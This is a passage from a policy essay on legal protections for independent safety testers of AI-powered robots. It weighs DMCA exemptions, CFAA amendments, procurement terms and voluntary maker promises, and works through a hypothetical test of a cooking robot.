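Suppose a lab wants to know whether a care robot handles older people more roughly than younger ones. The lab's trials show a difference, but the grip software is encrypted and the university's lawyer says the study may not count as security research, so the lab doesn't examine the software and publishes an incomplete paper. A few well-documented cases like this would probably help more than another letter signed by hundreds of people.

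The petition would also avoid the problem that caused the chatbot researchers' petition to fail, because decrypting a robot's software is plainly circumvention and a company can't prevent it by closing an account.

Arguments about public benefit would not be enough to win an exemption. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, explained that NTIA tends to look at exemptions as a matter of policy, while the Office considers what section 1201 authorizes it to do.

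#### Changing the statutes

Congress could amend section 1201 to protect testers' tools, which no petition can do, and the amendment would not expire. The Register said in 2024 that Congress might wish to act on AI research. NTIA went further and concluded that the rulemaking "may no longer be adequately tailored" to balance the interests of copyright owners and lawful users. But Congress might write something as narrow as the permanent exemption for security testing and then leave it unchanged for decades.

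Amending the CFAA would help most with testing servers. The simplest amendment would turn the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy into law, add unsafe behavior to the research it covers, and apply it to private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Makers would reasonably object that the policy covers uninvited tests of their servers. Prosecutors can use judgment in deciding whom to charge, but a company whose servers fail under a clumsy test wants compensation. Limiting protection to a tester's own accounts, as clause 4 does, would be a sensible compromise.

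#### Buyers, regulators and promises

Public buyers may be the quickest way to get an enforceable commitment. A city that buys delivery robots, or a public hospital that buys surgical ones, can refuse to buy from any maker that won't promise to leave independent testers alone. The contract should expressly let testers enforce the promise, because courts usually let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant them to. It should also require the maker to get the same promise from its suppliers and to apply the promise to every robot of that model, including those in private homes.

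The Army or a large hospital group spends enough to insist on such terms, but a small town probably doesn't. Few public bodies buy household robots in large numbers, so this route would help least with the robots most likely to be near children.

Safety regulators oversee more of the market. The FDA already requires makers of new connected devices to plan for coordinated disclosure, and it could encourage them to include a promise not to sue testers. It might need new authority from Congress to require that promise. For cars and home robots, regulators would first have to get makers to accept outside reports, which US rules don't generally require.

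A voluntary promise is the easiest kind of safe harbor to get, though also the easiest to lose. A maker could immediately publish clauses 2 to 9 as its own policy and authorize the tests, which would make it hard for the maker to sustain a claim for unauthorized access. But its policy couldn't bind the company that supplied its vision software. The makers that testers have most reason to worry about would also be the least likely to make such a promise.

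### One robot, seven acts

Suppose a university team buys a home robot that can cook. A small onboard model controls its grip, and a hosted model on the maker's servers plans its tasks. The maker has encrypted the robot's storage, and its terms ban reverse engineering. The team wants to know whether the robot leaves hot pans within a child's reach, not how to hack it.

| Act | Position today | Under the model clause |
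|---|---|---|
| Buying the machine | Lawful, though lying to the seller could raise a question of fraud | Lawful, and the team need not mention the test |
| Reading protected software | Exempt if the team is looking for a security flaw, but doubtful for this study; the maker could also sue for breach of contract | Protected |
| Copying model files | The same doubt about decryption; the copying is probably fair use, but a trade secret claim is possible | Protected if the team encrypts the copy and limits who has it |
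| Giving hostile instructions or surroundings | Probably not circumvention, but the maker may close the account | Protected; the maker must keep basic functions working |
| Probing the server link | Breaking encryption on the robot may violate section 1201; unexpected messages to the server may violate the CFAA | The team may study its own traffic and use its own accounts, but may not break into the servers |
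| Running physical trials | No lock to break, but the team is liable for injuries | Still liable for injuries; must carry insurance if a participant could be seriously hurt |
| Publishing results and tools | The team may choose when to publish its findings, but sharing a decryption program probably violates section 1201 | Warning after 7 days, details normally within 90; decryption program only to other testers, the maker and regulators |

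The model clause would help this team most with the software and the onboard model, where the current wording about security flaws leaves it exposed. It would also give the team less freedom over publication. A team that broke no lock and accepted no contract would not need the safe harbor, so it could ignore clause 7 and publish at once, as it can today.

Suppose the team uses a crash dummy in place of a child and finds that the robot leaves a hot pan at the edge of the counter in 6 of 200 trials. The team reports this to the maker on March 1. On March 8 it may tell owners to keep children out of the kitchen while the robot is cooking. If the maker neither fixes nor denies the problem, and no regulator steps in, the team may publish everything on May 30.

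The maker might reply that the hosted planner belongs to another AI company, which has made no promise. Under a voluntary policy, that company could still close the team's account or threaten to sue. To prevent this, the model clause would need one more sentence that extends all the maker's duties to any company whose software or servers the robot depends on.
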